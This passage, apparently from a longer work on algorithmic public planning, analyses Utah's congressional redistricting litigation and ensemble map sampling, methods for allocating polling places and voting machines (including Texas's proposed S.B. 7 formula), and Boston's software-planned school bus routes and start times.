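A legislature might reasonably want a fairness test that rejects most neutral maps, because geography can put a party at a disadvantage, as it does for urban parties in many states, and the test could correct for that. In Utah, however, the correction would have taken away the smaller party's only seat in an ordinary election. The test also conflicted with the rest of Proposition 4. Among the maps that one of the Legislature's own experts generated, those that were more compact or split fewer counties were more likely to fail it.

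S.B. 1011 included a separate test for intent, which compared a map's party shares, district by district, with those of a typical map in an ensemble. A map failed if it was further from typical than 95 percent of the ensemble. Map C was further from typical than 99.99 percent of Chen's maps, so it failed the Legislature's test when those maps were used as the ensemble.

An extreme result of this kind shows that the neutral rules, as programmed, probably do not explain the map. It does not show the mapmaker's intent, but Gibson had other evidence about that. Sean Trende, an elections analyst working for the Legislature, drew Map C by hand with each precinct's voting history on his screen, although Proposition 4 prohibits the use of such data. He also drew a map with a district in northern Salt Lake County, where Democrats are concentrated. The two committee chairs, who chose which maps to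 publish, left that one out.

### The Legislature's defense

In its *Legislative Defendants' Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, the Legislature called S.B. 1011 a good-faith effort to define terms that Proposition 4 had left vague. It noted that Gibson's August ruling had recognized its "discretion" to choose the best methods. It had published five maps, held hearings and received thousands of comments. It also argued that its tests came from experts in the field and that the plaintiffs' maps were the real partisan outliers.

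The Legislature's strongest textual point was that Proposition 4 mentions "measures of partisan symmetry" by name. Jonathan Katz, a Caltech political scientist and a leading authority on the partisan bias test, testified that the test is the only valid measure of partisan symmetry as he defines the term. His position is coherent, because if symmetry means that each party would get the same seats for the same votes, it can't be observed in a single election and has to be tested with hypothetical ones. Map A has an efficiency gap close to zero but is asymmetric in this sense, because with half the vote Democrats would win one seat and Republicans would win three.

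Katz's testimony gave less support to the law itself. He had not studied S.B. 1011 or Proposition 4, and his report did not mention Utah. On cross-examination he said that he would not identify a gerrymander by "one or two knife-edge, bright-line rules". He agreed that the mean-median difference does not suit a state that one party dominates. He and his co-authors had written that where one party is confident of a majority, the promise that the minority will win control once it has enough votes "seems empty". They had described an alternative standard for such states that adds protection for the minority party. Gibson gave the testimony little weight because it did not address whether the test works in Utah.

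The judge also rejected the textual argument. Proposition 4 refers to "measures" in the plural, and by 2018 the US Supreme Court had described the efficiency gap as a measure of partisan asymmetry. Trende cited an academic article for the view that only partisan bias counts, but it was published in 2020, so voters could not have had it in mind. The Legislature had discretion to choose methods that carried out the ban on favoritism, but not ones that defeated it.

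Gibson's alternative was to consider every suitable measure together, which experts on both sides endorsed. Michael Barber, a political scientist who testified for the Legislature, had written that the right approach is "not to search for a perfect test, but to use multiple appropriate metrics". The ruling gives little attention to the drawbacks. A legislature cannot know in advance how a judge will combine half a dozen scores, and the scores depend on analysts' choices. When Barber left one unusual Senate race out of the election data, Map C's efficiency gap rose from 11.7 to 18.06 percent. With a fixed cutoff, mapmakers know the standard in advance, but they can also easily draw maps to meet it. Every map that Trende submitted to the Legislature passed the bias test, including those with no Democratic district.

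### What each expert told the program

Chen, Trende and Barber all claimed to simulate neutral mapmaking in the same state, but their ensembles differed greatly. Trende generated two sets of 100,000 maps, and the figures here are for the set he called "Base".

| | County divisions | Population | Maps with a Democratic-leaning district | Same, among maps that pass the bias test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
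| Chen | 3 in every map | Exactly equal | 99.9% | 5 of 11 |
| Trende | Most often 8 | Total deviation usually 5,500 to 25,000 people | 60% | 16% |
| Barber | Median of 4 | Within 0.1% | About half | 6.5% |

How the programs treated counties greatly affected the maps they drew. Trende instructed the program to ignore the boundaries of several counties, including Salt Lake. Barber's program avoided splitting any county except Salt Lake, so it made the necessary splits there. Nearly 64 percent of Barber's maps cut Salt Lake County into four parts, although two would have been enough. Chen explained that a program that disregards county lines mixes voters almost at random, so each district starts to look like the whole state. Because Utah is a Republican state, this produces four Republican districts.

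The software that Trende and Barber used can only assign whole precincts, so it cannot make district populations exactly equal. Trende testified that it stops working properly if the analyst sets the population tolerance below 1 percent, and Barber had set it at 0.1 percent. Barber's 50,000 maps included only 14,668 different ones, and one map appeared 113 times in a row. Barber replied that a map that meets the criteria well should appear more often. Repetition can be legitimate in a weighted sample, but this explanation is hard to accept because some of the repeated maps had strangely shaped districts.

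Trende also objected that the maps in Chen's ensemble were "too compact for what real people were thinking when they were drawing". An ensemble can represent either the maps that people would plausibly draw or the maps that follow the rules as closely as possible. Proposition 4 supports the second baseline, because it requires compliance "to the greatest extent practicable" and ranks the criteria. The Legislature argued that it could still balance the criteria. That argument would be stronger in Ireland, where the law does not rank the aims for constituencies.

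Both Chen's program and a subset of Trende's ensembles supported the finding against Map C. Chen made the subset by keeping only the maps with four or fewer county divisions. Compared with those maps, Map C's least Republican district was outside the range that Trende had treated as normal.

### Checking that the sample is representative

Even if everyone agrees on the rules, the program has to explore the possible maps widely enough. Gold proved that ReCom can fail to do this. The proof uses a square grid with three districts, arranged so that merging any adjacent pair produces the same shape, in which a corridor two squares wide joins two large areas and a thin connection attaches a third area to the corridor's middle. To divide this shape evenly, the two new districts would have to run side by side along at least half the corridor. But a random spanning tree nearly always contains links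 across the corridor, and two such links in each half make an even division impossible.

If each half of the corridor is *m* squares long, and *m* is even, the chance that a random tree allows an even division is at most

2 × (8/9)^(*m*/2)

That is about 0.6 percent when *m* is 100 and 1 in 65,000 when *m* is 200. The expected wait for a new map therefore grows exponentially with the size of the grid. Nobody is likely to begin with districts like these, and Gold accepts that ReCom works efficiently in practice. But the result rules out a guarantee of efficiency from every starting map, so an expert who presents an ensemble should offer evidence that the run that produced it worked.

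*Quantifying Gerrymandering in Ohio* (Herschlag, Mattingly and Zhou, 2026) gives an example of such evidence. Ohio's constitution has strict rules about dividing counties and large cities, which can trap a sampler. The researchers first ran a version of ReCom from four different starting maps, and the four runs still disagreed after extensive sampling. They then switched to a newer program, Cycle Walk, which can make both small and large changes to a map. They let it break the county rules during the search, at a penalty, and threw out the maps that did not comply. For their main ensemble, fewer than 1 percent of the maps they checked complied. The four runs now agreed closely, with a worst result of 1.0068 on a standard statistic that equals 1 when separate runs match.

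They also had to decide what counted as neutral. Ohio's mapmakers had never stated their criteria in full, so the researchers inferred them from the official maps and tuned the ensemble to match. They left out minority representation because of the US Supreme Court's decision in *Louisiana v. Callais*, which weakened the Voting Rights Act. If mapmakers split cities for partisan reasons, however, a baseline built this way would treat the splitting as neutral policy. The researchers therefore built another ensemble that kept more cities and townships whole, and the partisan results barely changed.

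In Utah, by contrast, the county rule raised the share of maps with a Democratic-leaning district from about half to nearly all. The states probably differ because Utah's only competitive question was whether to divide Salt Lake County, while Ohio has 15 districts and several Democratic cities. Finding that settings hardly matter in one state therefore doesn't justify skipping the check in another.

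### The near-tie of 2026

Herschlag and colleagues also measured symmetry, but differently from Utah's law. They compared the seats each party would win with the same vote share, from 50 to 55 percent, and averaged the results across 31 past elections. They then compared Ohio's 2025 map with their ensemble rather than requiring a perfect score. Only 4 of the ensemble's 20,000 maps were less symmetric than the 2025 map. With the votes from the 2018 governor's race, in which Democrats got almost 48 percent, the 2025 map would give them three seats, while the most common result in the ensemble was seven.

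In November 2026, a strong Democratic swing gave the party eight of Ohio's 15 seats under that same map. The researchers conclude that the swing overcame a gerrymander, not that the map was fair. Under the same map, the votes from the 2026 governor's race would have given Democrats ten seats, one more than the most common result in the ensemble. When a map spreads one party's voters thinly to win extra seats, that party can lose several of them at once.

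Utah's election was more awkward for the court, because Gibson had described a tied statewide vote as "a condition that simply does not occur in Utah". Democratic candidates for Congress received 491,225 votes and Republicans 485,346, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Democrats got more votes in Utah congressional races than the GOP* (2026). Two years earlier, Republicans had received nearly twice as many votes as Democrats. Despite their statewide lead, Democrats won only one of the four seats under Map 1. Ben McAdams, who won that seat, led by 72 to 25 percent in the early returns reported in Gehrke's *Utah will again have a Democrat in Congress* (2026), so the party had far more votes in his district than it needed.

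That is the outcome the partisan bias test predicted for Map 1. The map no longer scores well on the efficiency gap either. If turnout had been equal across districts, Democrats winning one seat in four with 50.3 percent of the vote would give a gap of almost 26 percent in the Republicans' favor. Dan McCay, a departing Republican state senator, said on election night that the Legislature's map would probably have elected two Democrats. Map C's zero bias implies the same, but only if votes shift equally everywhere, and different districts would also have attracted different candidates and campaigns. Adding up the 2026 precinct returns within Map C's boundaries, as Herschlag and colleagues did for Ohio's maps, would be a better test.

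A petition to repeal Proposition 4 failed, and Map 1 governed the 2026 election. The Legislature has since passed a law that lets three-judge panels hear some constitutional cases. The plaintiffs have challenged the law and argue that the outcome will determine which court hears future attempts to overturn Proposition 4. The Utah Supreme Court heard arguments in October but had not ruled by December 4. That day, KSL's *Utah Supreme Court justice who signed Proposition 4 repeal petition will stay* reported that Justice Michael Menssen, who signed the petition before joining the court, could remain on the case.

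One close election does not justify the Legislature's test, but it does mean that a fair assessment has to cover both close and lopsided years. A congressional map normally lasts for five elections. If Democrats got 37 percent of the vote in four of them and tied in the fifth, they would win five of the decade's 20 seats under Map A and two under Map B. The parties would have to tie in at least three of the five elections for Democrats to win more seats under Map B. Anyone who writes such a test for Utah now has to estimate how often the parties will tie, and S.B. 1011 in effect assumed that they would tie in every election.

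## Allocating polling places and voting machines

Local officials usually decide which polling places to open and how to divide a limited supply of machines and staff among them. Software can help with both decisions, but officials must first choose whom to count, what to measure for each person and how to combine the measurements into a score.

### Whom to count

Suppose two precincts each have 1,000 eligible voters. In the first, 800 have registered and officials expect 400 to vote in person on Election Day. In the second, 600 have registered and officials expect 200. A county with 12 machines would split them six and six if it counted eligible voters, seven and five if it counted registered voters, and eight and four if it counted expected voters.

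The number of registered voters can be a poor guide to how many people will stand in line to vote. *Method to allocate voting resources with unequal ballots and/or education* (Allen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) examines the 2012 presidential election in Franklin County, Ohio. Only 39 percent of registered voters there voted on Election Day, and the number at each polling place ranged from 76 to 2,976.

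But anyone can check a count of registered voters, while a forecast depends on somebody's judgment. A forecast can also perpetuate low turnout. If long lines drive people away at one election and officials plan the next one from that turnout, the precinct will get fewer machines and its lines may be just as long. Counting eligible voters avoids this problem, but it leaves machines idle wherever turnout stays low.

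### Measuring the trip

*Measuring and mitigating voting access disparities* found that the ranking of racial groups by distance to their polling places depended on how distance was measured. The researchers calculated the straight-line distance between home and 2020 polling place for 11.8 million registered voters in Florida and 5.3 million in North Carolina. By this measure, white voters in Florida lived farthest from their polling places, at an average of 1.26 miles, while Black voters averaged 0.87 miles.

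To allow for local differences in traffic, car ownership and everyday travel, the researchers then divided each voter's distance by the distance to the nearest school or library, their proxy for a routine trip. This reversed the order in Florida, where the median ratio was 1.09 for white voters, 1.24 for Black voters and 1.26 for Hispanic voters. In North Carolina, American Indian voters had the longest average trip in miles but the shortest relative to the typical distance between voters in the same precinct.

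The researchers prefer the comparison with schools and libraries, though they acknowledge that they cannot tell from the numbers which measure is right. One drawback is that a neighborhood far from any school will seem well served, because its polling place is no farther away than everything else.

They also measured load, the number of voters assigned to each polling place, as a proxy for waiting time. The racial differences in load did not seem large enough to matter much. In Florida, the average Black voter's polling place served about 4,200 voters, compared with about 4,800 for the average white voter. However, load does not account for the number of machines or the length of the ballot, so it does not show who waits longer.

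### Adding up the trips

A weighted sum of the average trip and the farthest trip, like the one in the road example, does not reflect how the other trips are distributed. If three voters travel 0, 80 and 100 meters, the average trip is 60 meters and the farthest is 100. Both figures are the same if they travel 40, 40 and 100 meters, although the burden is then shared more evenly.

Horton and colleagues recommend the *Kolm-Pollak score*, which does distinguish between these cases. For *N* voters with distances *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, it is

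K = (1/β) × ln[(e^(β*z*₁) + … + e^(β*z*ₙ)) / *N*]

The result is a distance. If everyone traveled exactly that far, the situation would count as equally good overall. The number β sets how strongly the score penalizes inequality. When β is close to zero, the score is close to the average trip, and when β is very large, it is close to the farthest trip. To set β, planners choose an aversion to inequality, ε, usually between 0.5 and 2, and multiply it by the sum of the distances divided by the sum of their squares. (Horton and colleagues give ε a minus sign when the quantity is a burden, such as distance.)

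Their example has four groups of four people, all with an average trip of 100.

| Trips | Score, ε = 1 | Score, ε = 2 | Score, ε = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50, 75, 125, 150 | 106.7 | 112.7 | 146.8 |
| 0, 0, 200, 200 | 124.0 | 143.4 | 197.2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 400 | 142.9 | 190.9 | 389.0 |

In the last row with ε = 1, β is 400/160,000, or 0.0025. The four exponentials are 1, 1, 1 and 2.718, which average 1.43. The natural logarithm of 1.43 is 0.357, and dividing that by 0.0025 gives about 143.

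An official who had to defend a value of ε in public could state how much more an extra meter of travel counts for people who already travel farther. Residents could then argue about whether that is fair without following the formula. Adding a meter to someone's trip raises the score in proportion to e^(β*z), where *z* is the distance that person already travels. When Horton and colleagues placed supermarkets in Santa Rosa, California, with ε = 1, β was 0.000693 per meter, so an extra meter counted twice as much for one resident as for another who lived 1 km closer to a store. With ε = 2, it would have counted four times as much.

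The exchange rate depends on the distances to the polling places, which are unknown until the software has chosen the sites. Horton and colleagues estimated β from existing trips and then relocated all the polling places in each of five cities. They aimed for ε = 2, but the plans reflected values between 0.55 and 1.56. A second run, with β recalculated from the first plan, came within 0.02 of the target in every city. The scores from the two runs differed by less than 1 percent, so the error hardly affected overall access, though plans with similar scores can still use different sites.

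They also planned early voting sites for Gwinnett County, Georgia. The 157 candidate buildings included 77 churches and five fire stations, which the planners preferred to avoid. They added a penalty in meters for each, so the program would choose one only if it improved the score by at least that much. They also required the program to keep at least ten of the 12 existing sites, because moving a polling place can reduce turnout. With 20 sites, the lowest score was 3,197 meters using eight churches and fire stations, 3,263 using two and 3,524 using none. Increasing the number of sites made a bigger difference. Under the same penalty rule, the score fell from 4,926 meters with 12 sites to 2,620 with 30.

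The Kolm-Pollak score treats voters as individuals. The Florida and North Carolina researchers instead calculated the average distance for each racial group and minimized the largest of these averages. This can protect a minority that an overall average would neglect, but it gives a group of a few hundred people as much influence on the plan as a group of millions. The result also depends on how distance is measured. The program used miles, so in Florida it gave priority to white voters, whose average trip was the longest in miles but the shortest relative to schools and libraries. Its plans still shortened the average trip for every group and brought each group's median ratio down to 1 in both states.

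Limiting the load at each polling place required more new sites. A cap of 1.5 times the average load required 690 additional sites in Florida and 432 in North Carolina, and a cap of 1.1 times required about twice as many. The researchers assumed that officials could assign any voter to any site, regardless of precinct lines.

### Dividing 12 machines between two precincts

Even if every voter lives near a polling place, the county still has to divide its voting machines among them. Suppose a county has 12 machines for two precincts, each expecting 600 voters over a 780-minute day. Voting takes 4 minutes per person in the first precinct and 8 in the second, where the ballot has more contests.

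The load on a precinct's machines is the total voting time divided by the machine time available. With six machines each, the first precinct has a load of 2,400/4,680, or 51 percent, and the second has 4,800/4,680, or 103 percent. The second precinct's machines can serve only 585 people before closing time, so its line tends to grow all day. Giving the first precinct four machines and the second eight makes both loads 77 percent.

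Equal loads don't produce equal waits. If voters arrive at random at a steady average rate and voting times vary randomly too, the standard formula for the average wait is

P × *t* / (*m* × (1 − load))

where P is the chance that all the machines are busy, *t* is the average voting time and *m* is the number of machines. In both precincts, *t*/*m* is 1 minute and the load is 77 percent, so only P differs. Four machines are all busy 54 percent of the time and eight are all busy 39 percent of the time. The average waits are therefore about 2.3 minutes and 1.7 minutes. No other whole-number split brings them closer together.

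Voters don't arrive at a steady rate, however. Allen and colleagues assumed that twice as many people per hour arrive in the first two and last two hours of a 13-hour day as at other times. The split of four and eight then can't keep up during the rush, when about 71 people an hour arrive at each precinct and only 60 can be served.

| Machines | Load | Average wait, steady arrivals | Wait at the end of a rush |
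|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 51%, 103% | 0.1 min, growing all day | 0, 68 min |
| 5 and 7 | 62%, 88% | 0.5, 6.3 min | 0, 41 min |
| 4 and 8 | 77%, 77% | 2.3, 1.7 min | 21, 21 min |

The last column counts only the backlog from having too few machines and ignores random variation, so actual waits would often be longer. The longest wait is shortest with the split of four and eight, but voters in the first precinct may object that they now wait 21 minutes at rush hour so that voters in the other precinct wait 47 minutes less.

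The county could also merge the two precincts into one polling place with all 12 machines. The average wait with steady arrivals would fall to about 0.7 minutes, because voters arriving in a random surge from one precinct could use machines that the other did not need. Merging would not shorten the 21-minute wait at rush hour, because there would still be too few machines. Some voters would also have to travel farther.

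### The 30-minute limit

*Optimal Consolidation of Polling Locations* describes a program that chooses which polling places to keep, reassigns precincts to them and distributes the equipment. It minimizes the extra distance voters travel while ensuring that most of them wait no longer than a set limit, such as 30 minutes. If the program adds up the extra distance over all voters, it will choose the same plan as one that minimizes the average trip, because the current trips are fixed. It will then have the same drawback for outlying voters.

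The 30-minute figure comes from a presidential commission set up after the long lines of 2012. According to *Managing Polling Place Resources* (Stewart, 2015), the benchmark was that no voter should wait longer than that to check in. Modelers have turned this into different rules. The consolidation model applies it to most voters, while Allen and colleagues applied it to 99 percent of voters at each polling place. Georgia Tech's *Georgia Election Planning Tools* calculate how many machines a polling place needs for any maximum wait an official enters.

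With such a limit, the software doesn't count shortening a wait from 29 minutes to 5 as an improvement. *Efficient, Fast, and Fair Voting Through Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2025), a proposal for transferring equipment between polling places, deliberately treats all waits under 30 minutes as equally good so that scarce equipment can go where waits are longer. That is reasonable if voters tolerate half an hour, but a 29-minute wait may keep someone on a short lunch break from voting.

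Allen and colleagues tested the limit on Franklin County's 475 polling places. They estimated voting times from a mock election with 60 people, in which the average ranged from 5.7 minutes for a ballot with three local issues to 9.1 minutes for one with nine. For each polling place, a search program tried different numbers of machines in a simulated election until it found the fewest that met the limit. The researchers compared the results with Ohio's rule of at least one machine per 175 registered voters, and with a standard queueing formula that assumes steady arrivals.

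| Method | Machines | Average wait | Longest wait | Polling places over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per 175 registered voters | 4,865 | 3.7 min | 68.8 min | 64 |
| Queueing formula | 3,952 | 5.2 min | 54.7 min | 107 |
| Simulation and search | 3,952 | 5.2 min | 33.5 min | 11 |

The search program halved the longest wait with 19 percent fewer machines than Ohio's rule required. But the average wait was longer, so someone who cares most about voters' total time in line could prefer the old rule, if the county can afford it. The comparison also favors the search program, because the researchers tested its plan in the same kind of simulation they had used to design it, whereas real elections have broken machines and wrong turnout forecasts.

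Small errors in a forecast can greatly lengthen waits. At one simulated polling place with 880 voters and 12 machines, removing one machine raised the longest wait from 27 to 46 minutes. *Touchscreen Voting Machines Cause Long Lines and Disenfranchise Voters* (2008) found in its own simulations that when the time to vote rose from 4.6 to 5 minutes, the share of precincts where someone waited over an hour rose from 0.1 percent to 10 percent.

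An earlier simulation of Franklin County, using 2008 election data, allocated a fixed number of machines to make waits as equal as possible. The average wait fell by 36 percent, according to *Voting-machine-allocation method could reduce voters' wait time by 36 percent* (2010), a University of Cincinnati press release. The new allocation also shortened waits for 23,000 people who had stood in line for more than half an hour. Equalizing waits can therefore also reduce the average if the original allocation was poor enough.

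These methods require measurements of how long people take to vote in each place. For a federal lawsuit in Michigan, Allen and colleagues recorded averages of 4.0 minutes in Ontwa and 15.27 minutes in Detroit. They attribute the gap to some mix of ballot length, education and how carefully people voted. Under a rule that gives both places the same number of machines per voter, Detroit's machines would have almost four times the load.

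### Who waits and who gives up

Simulations predict waits, but few officials record how long voters actually wait. In *Racial Disparities in Voting Wait Times*, Chen, Haggag and colleagues (2020) estimated waits in the 2016 presidential election from smartphone locations. They selected phones that came within 60 meters of a polling place on Election Day and were located inside the building at least once. To exclude people who lived or worked there, they dropped any phone that also spent time there in the week before or after. That left 154,489 likely voters at 43,413 polling places.

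The average visit to the polls lasted 19 minutes, including the time spent voting, and 18 percent of visits exceeded half an hour. Voters in an entirely Black neighborhood spent about 5 minutes (29 percent) longer at the polls than voters in an entirely white one, and were 74 percent more likely to spend over 30 minutes there. Within a single county, the gap was about 3 minutes. Using survey data, Stewart also found a racial gap in 2012, when waits averaged 23 minutes for Black voters and 12 for white voters.

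Chen and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that voter ID laws, the local party in power or bunched arrivals explained the racial gap in waiting times. Load, the number of registered voters assigned to a polling place, also explained little of it. This is a reason to doubt that load is a good proxy for waiting, and to be cautious about the small racial differences in load in Florida and North Carolina. The gap was larger at busy polling places, which suggests that they had too few machines or staff for the number of voters.

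The smartphone data miss some of the worst experiences. The researchers excluded visits longer than two hours to avoid counting poll workers, which also excluded any voter who waited that long. They suspect that a number of the people whose visits lasted only 1 to 5 minutes saw the line and left, but the data don't distinguish them from people who voted quickly. People who heard about the line and stayed home do not appear in the data.

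A planner that minimizes the average recorded wait could therefore seem to succeed by driving people away. In the example with two precincts, if 60 voters left the slower precinct without voting, the load on its six machines would drop from 103 to 92 percent and waits would shorten. Counting each person who leaves as a very long wait could prevent this, if poll workers recorded departures. Estimating how many people never came is harder and would require comparing turnout between similar neighborhoods with different waits or distances to polling places.

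Stewart adds that more machines do not help when the line forms at the check-in table. In 2012, early voting lines were more likely to form there than Election Day lines were. But long lines are predictable, since the states with long waits in 2008 generally had them again in 2012.

### Texas's proposed formula

Whoever picks polling places could also use distance to keep particular voters away. *Selecting Voting Locations for Fun and Profit* (2020) models this as a computational problem. Each voter will travel only a limited distance, and someone chooses sites to help a favored candidate. A computer can solve the problem efficiently if no voter can reach more than one possible site.

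Legislators can limit such manipulation by fixing the distribution in law. In 2021, the Texas Senate passed a version of *S.B. No. 7* with a formula for counties of at least a million people. Each state House district in such a county would get the same share of the county's polling places as its share of the county's eligible voters, rounded up. Staff and voting equipment would have to follow nearly the same shares.

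Bryan Hughes, the Republican senator who wrote the bill, said he wanted polling places "distributed equally throughout the county, not favoring one party or the other". He argued that the formula would stop both Republican and Democratic counties from putting all their sites in friendly areas. The formula is simple, and anyone with the voter counts can check whether a county has complied.

*Polling places for urban voters of color would be cut* (Texas Tribune, 2021) compared the formula's results with the sites that counties had used in 2020. In Harris County, which includes Houston, 13 of the 24 districts would have lost polling places, all of them represented by Democrats. A suburban Republican district would have gained the most sites, 18, and a district where about 86 percent of voting-age citizens were Black or Hispanic would have lost the most, 11. In Tarrant County, which includes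 Fort Worth, two Democratic and two Republican districts would have lost sites, but the Democratic ones would have lost more. One of them would have lost 18, half its total.

The formula does not mention party or race, but it has this effect because it counts voters rather than all residents. House districts have nearly equal total populations, but some have many more children and noncitizens than others. A district with 120,000 eligible voters would get twice as many sites as one with 60,000, even if both had 200,000 residents. The Tribune described the formula as using registered voters, whereas the bill refers to eligible ones. Counting eligible people who had not registered might have reduced the shift toward Republican districts, but probably would not have eliminated it.

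Someone who thinks every eligible voter should have an equal share of polling places could accept this result and conclude that the 2020 sites were unfair to the suburbs. But people in these counties could vote at any polling place, including one near work, and Heider Garcia, who ran elections in Tarrant County, found it odd to tie sites to where voters live under such a system. The number of sites is also a poor measure of capacity. Isabel Longoria, Garcia's counterpart in Harris County, pointed out that a suburb may have a school gymnasium with room for 20 or 30 machines, while a historically Black neighborhood may need two smaller sites to serve as many people.

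The equipment rule also ignored ballot length. If the two precincts in the machine example were separate districts of the same size, the formula would give each of them six machines, the split that overloads the slower precinct.

The Texas House removed the formula from its version of S.B. 7, and the bill never became law. The formula would have applied only to the largest counties, most of them Democratic. More than 60 other counties that let people vote at any polling place in the county would have kept looser rules, which weakens Hughes's claim that the formula was meant to restrain both parties.

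### Disputes over sites in 2026

Texas later changed the number of polling places instead of their distribution, with a 2023 law that raised the minimum for counties with countywide voting. Harris County then had to open over 100 more locations for the 2024 primary than in 2020 or 2022. Some counties could not find the money or buildings to comply. In 2025 the Legislature passed a bill to undo the increase, according to Votebeat's *Texas Legislature approves bill to ease polling place requirements for countywide voting* (2025). Supporters said it would save money, while some Democrats warned that counties would close sites.

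In September 2026, Tarrant County's commissioners approved 224 Election Day sites, 92 fewer than in 2022 (The Dispute Index, *Tarrant County's 92 polling-site cuts*, 2026). The vote was 3 to 2, with both Democrats opposed. In October, voters sued, accusing Republican officials of intentionally making it harder for Black and Hispanic residents to vote (Rivas, *Tarrant County voters sue to block GOP polling site cuts*, 2026). Rivas's article appeared on Democracy Docket, a news site founded by a Democratic election lawyer.

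The number of closures does not show how much harder voting became. If turnout matched that of 2022, each remaining site would serve about 41 percent more people on average. If the county moved the machines and staff from the closed sites to the open ones, random delays could even get shorter, as in the merged precinct. Trips would get longer, mostly for people near the closed sites. A useful assessment would compare distances and machines per expected voter before and after the cuts for each part of the county, though it would not show what the commissioners intended.

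A similar dispute arose in Clarendon County, South Carolina, where a local official accused the county of deliberately disenfranchising Black voters by merging polling places. Cohen's *South Carolina county deliberately disenfranchising Black voters by closing poll sites* cites an analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union of South Carolina, which found that the mergers affected over 61 percent of the county's Black voting population. To judge whether the burden was unequal, one would also need the percentage of white voters affected and the distance each group must travel to its new polling places.

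In North Carolina, disputes over early voting sites were partly about who should choose them. Michels (2026), in *Squabbles over early voting sites are déjà vu for several NC counties*, reports that disputes from the primaries returned as counties chose sites for the general election, and that local board members described pressure from the state auditor.

*Alaska sued over failure to open voting locations advertised to voters* (Rivas, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that state officials told voters about in-person absentee voting locations that then failed to open. Democrats alleged that officials failed to properly operate at least 18 rural locations, according to Political Wire's *Democrats File Suit Over Closed Polling Places in Alaska* (2026). A program that treats every listed site as open would overestimate access in such places. Planners could instead score each plan many times,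 with a few sites closed at random each time, which would favor plans that leave rural voters a second place to vote within reach.

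## Routing school buses and placing fire companies

A plan for school buses affects families every school day, especially if it also sets school start times, while a plan for polling places affects voters on a few days a year. Boston and Louisville used software to plan bus routes and start times together. Families in Boston rejected the new schedule before it began, and in Louisville most buses ran late on the first day. New York's fire department had used mathematical models to place its companies half a century earlier, and people still disagree about the results.

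### Why staggered start times save buses

In *Incorporating Equity into the School Bus Scheduling Problem*, Banerjee and Smilowitz (2018) give an example of two schools with two morning routes each. If the schools start at the same time, all four routes run at once and the district needs four buses. If School A starts 45 minutes before School B, each bus can finish a route for A, then run one for B, so two buses are enough. In general, a district needs as many buses as it has routes running at the busiest moment, counting the drive to the next route as part of each route.

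To get that saving, at least one school has to move. Suppose both now start at 8:30. School A could start 45 minutes earlier, or A could start 20 minutes earlier and B 25 minutes later. The changes add up to 45 minutes either way, so a planner that minimizes the total has no reason to prefer one schedule to the other. Banerjee and Smilowitz instead minimize

buses + φ × the largest change at any school

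where φ is a weight. Keeping the current times scores 4, moving only A scores 2 + 45φ, and moving both scores 2 + 25φ. The program will therefore move both schools if φ is below 0.08 and neither if it is higher. A district that sets φ at 0.08 is willing to run one more bus to spare the worst-affected school 12.5 minutes of change.

### How the MIT program planned routes and times together

The program that Boston used came from three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, explain how it plans routes when start times are fixed:

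1. It assigns each student to a stop within walking distance, using as few stops as it can.
2. It links each school's stops into trips that fit the buses and the limit on riding time. It does this in several ways for each school, some with fewer buses and others with shorter rides.
3. It picks one of these sets of trips for each school so that the district as a whole needs the fewest buses.
4. It assigns the trips to individual buses.

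Most of the improvement over older methods came from the third step. The set of trips that uses the fewest buses for one school may include trips so long that a bus has no time to serve another school. In tests, giving the program two sets to choose from for each school improved its results by 20 percent.

Choosing start times as well is much harder. Even with only three possible times for each of Boston's 125 schools, there are more than 10^59 schedules, too many to work out bus routes for each. The researchers therefore used a proxy for transport costs. The program scores every pair of trips by how easily one bus could do both. A pair scores −1 if the bus could begin the second trip as soon as it finished the first, and the score rises to 0 as the gap grows to a set limit. With a limit of 30 minutes, a 10-minute gap scores −2/3. The program then looks for the schedule with the lowest total.

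Used alone, this proxy left too few schools at the early and late ends of the morning, which increased the number of buses. The researchers fixed this by adding a reward for spreading out start times.

The program treats other aims as penalties for giving a school a certain time, or two schools a certain combination of times. Boston, for example, did not want large neighboring high schools to dismiss at the same moment and crowd a transit stop. The program adds up the penalties using weights the district chooses. It searches for a good schedule by repeatedly picking a few schools at random and finding the best times for them while keeping the other schools' times the same.

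### Boston approves a schedule and withdraws it

Boston Public Schools launched a national competition for a better bus routing method in the winter of 2016, and a team from MIT won, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. Until then, staff had planned the routes by hand and used 650 buses. The team's program found routes that needed only 530. To ease the transition, the district removed 50 buses in the fall of 2017, which saved almost $5 million a year. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

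Changing start times could have cut the fleet to 450. Most of the existing times dated from 1990, when the district assigned its schools start times of 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30. The schools were supposed to rotate through these times every five years but never did. By 2017, 74 percent of high school students started before 8:00, although medical research links early starts to lost sleep and poorer health in teenagers.

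In the fall of 2016, the district had begun surveying parents and staff, who rated every quarter hour from 7:00 to 9:30 on a scale of 1 to 7. They disagreed widely, even within a single school, and Bertsimas and colleagues calculated that each extra point of average satisfaction could require dozens more buses. The district therefore looked for broader shared aims, holding 17 community meetings and reaching about 10,000 people through its outreach. Four aims emerged: later starts for high schools, fewer elementary students dismissed after 4:00, priority for schools with many special education students, and spending transport savings in classrooms. The district also wanted to pursue all four equitably.

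On December 6, 2017, the School Committee voted unanimously for a policy based on these aims, and the district published a time for every school. WBUR (2017) reported that 105 of the 125 schools would change times. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 a.m. would fall from 74 to 6 percent, and the share of elementary students dismissed after 4:00 p.m. would fall from 33 to 15 percent. The district expected to save another $12 million a year. The median change was one hour, but some elementary schools would start at 7:15 a.m. instead of 9:30. Boston Magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won't Change Start Times in 2018* reported that younger students could finish as early as 1:15 p.m.

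More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the schedule. About 80 testified against it at a School Committee meeting, where some parents carried signs reading "Families over algorithms". On December 22, 16 days after the vote, Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the schedule, but the district kept the new bus routes.

### Why families rejected the schedule

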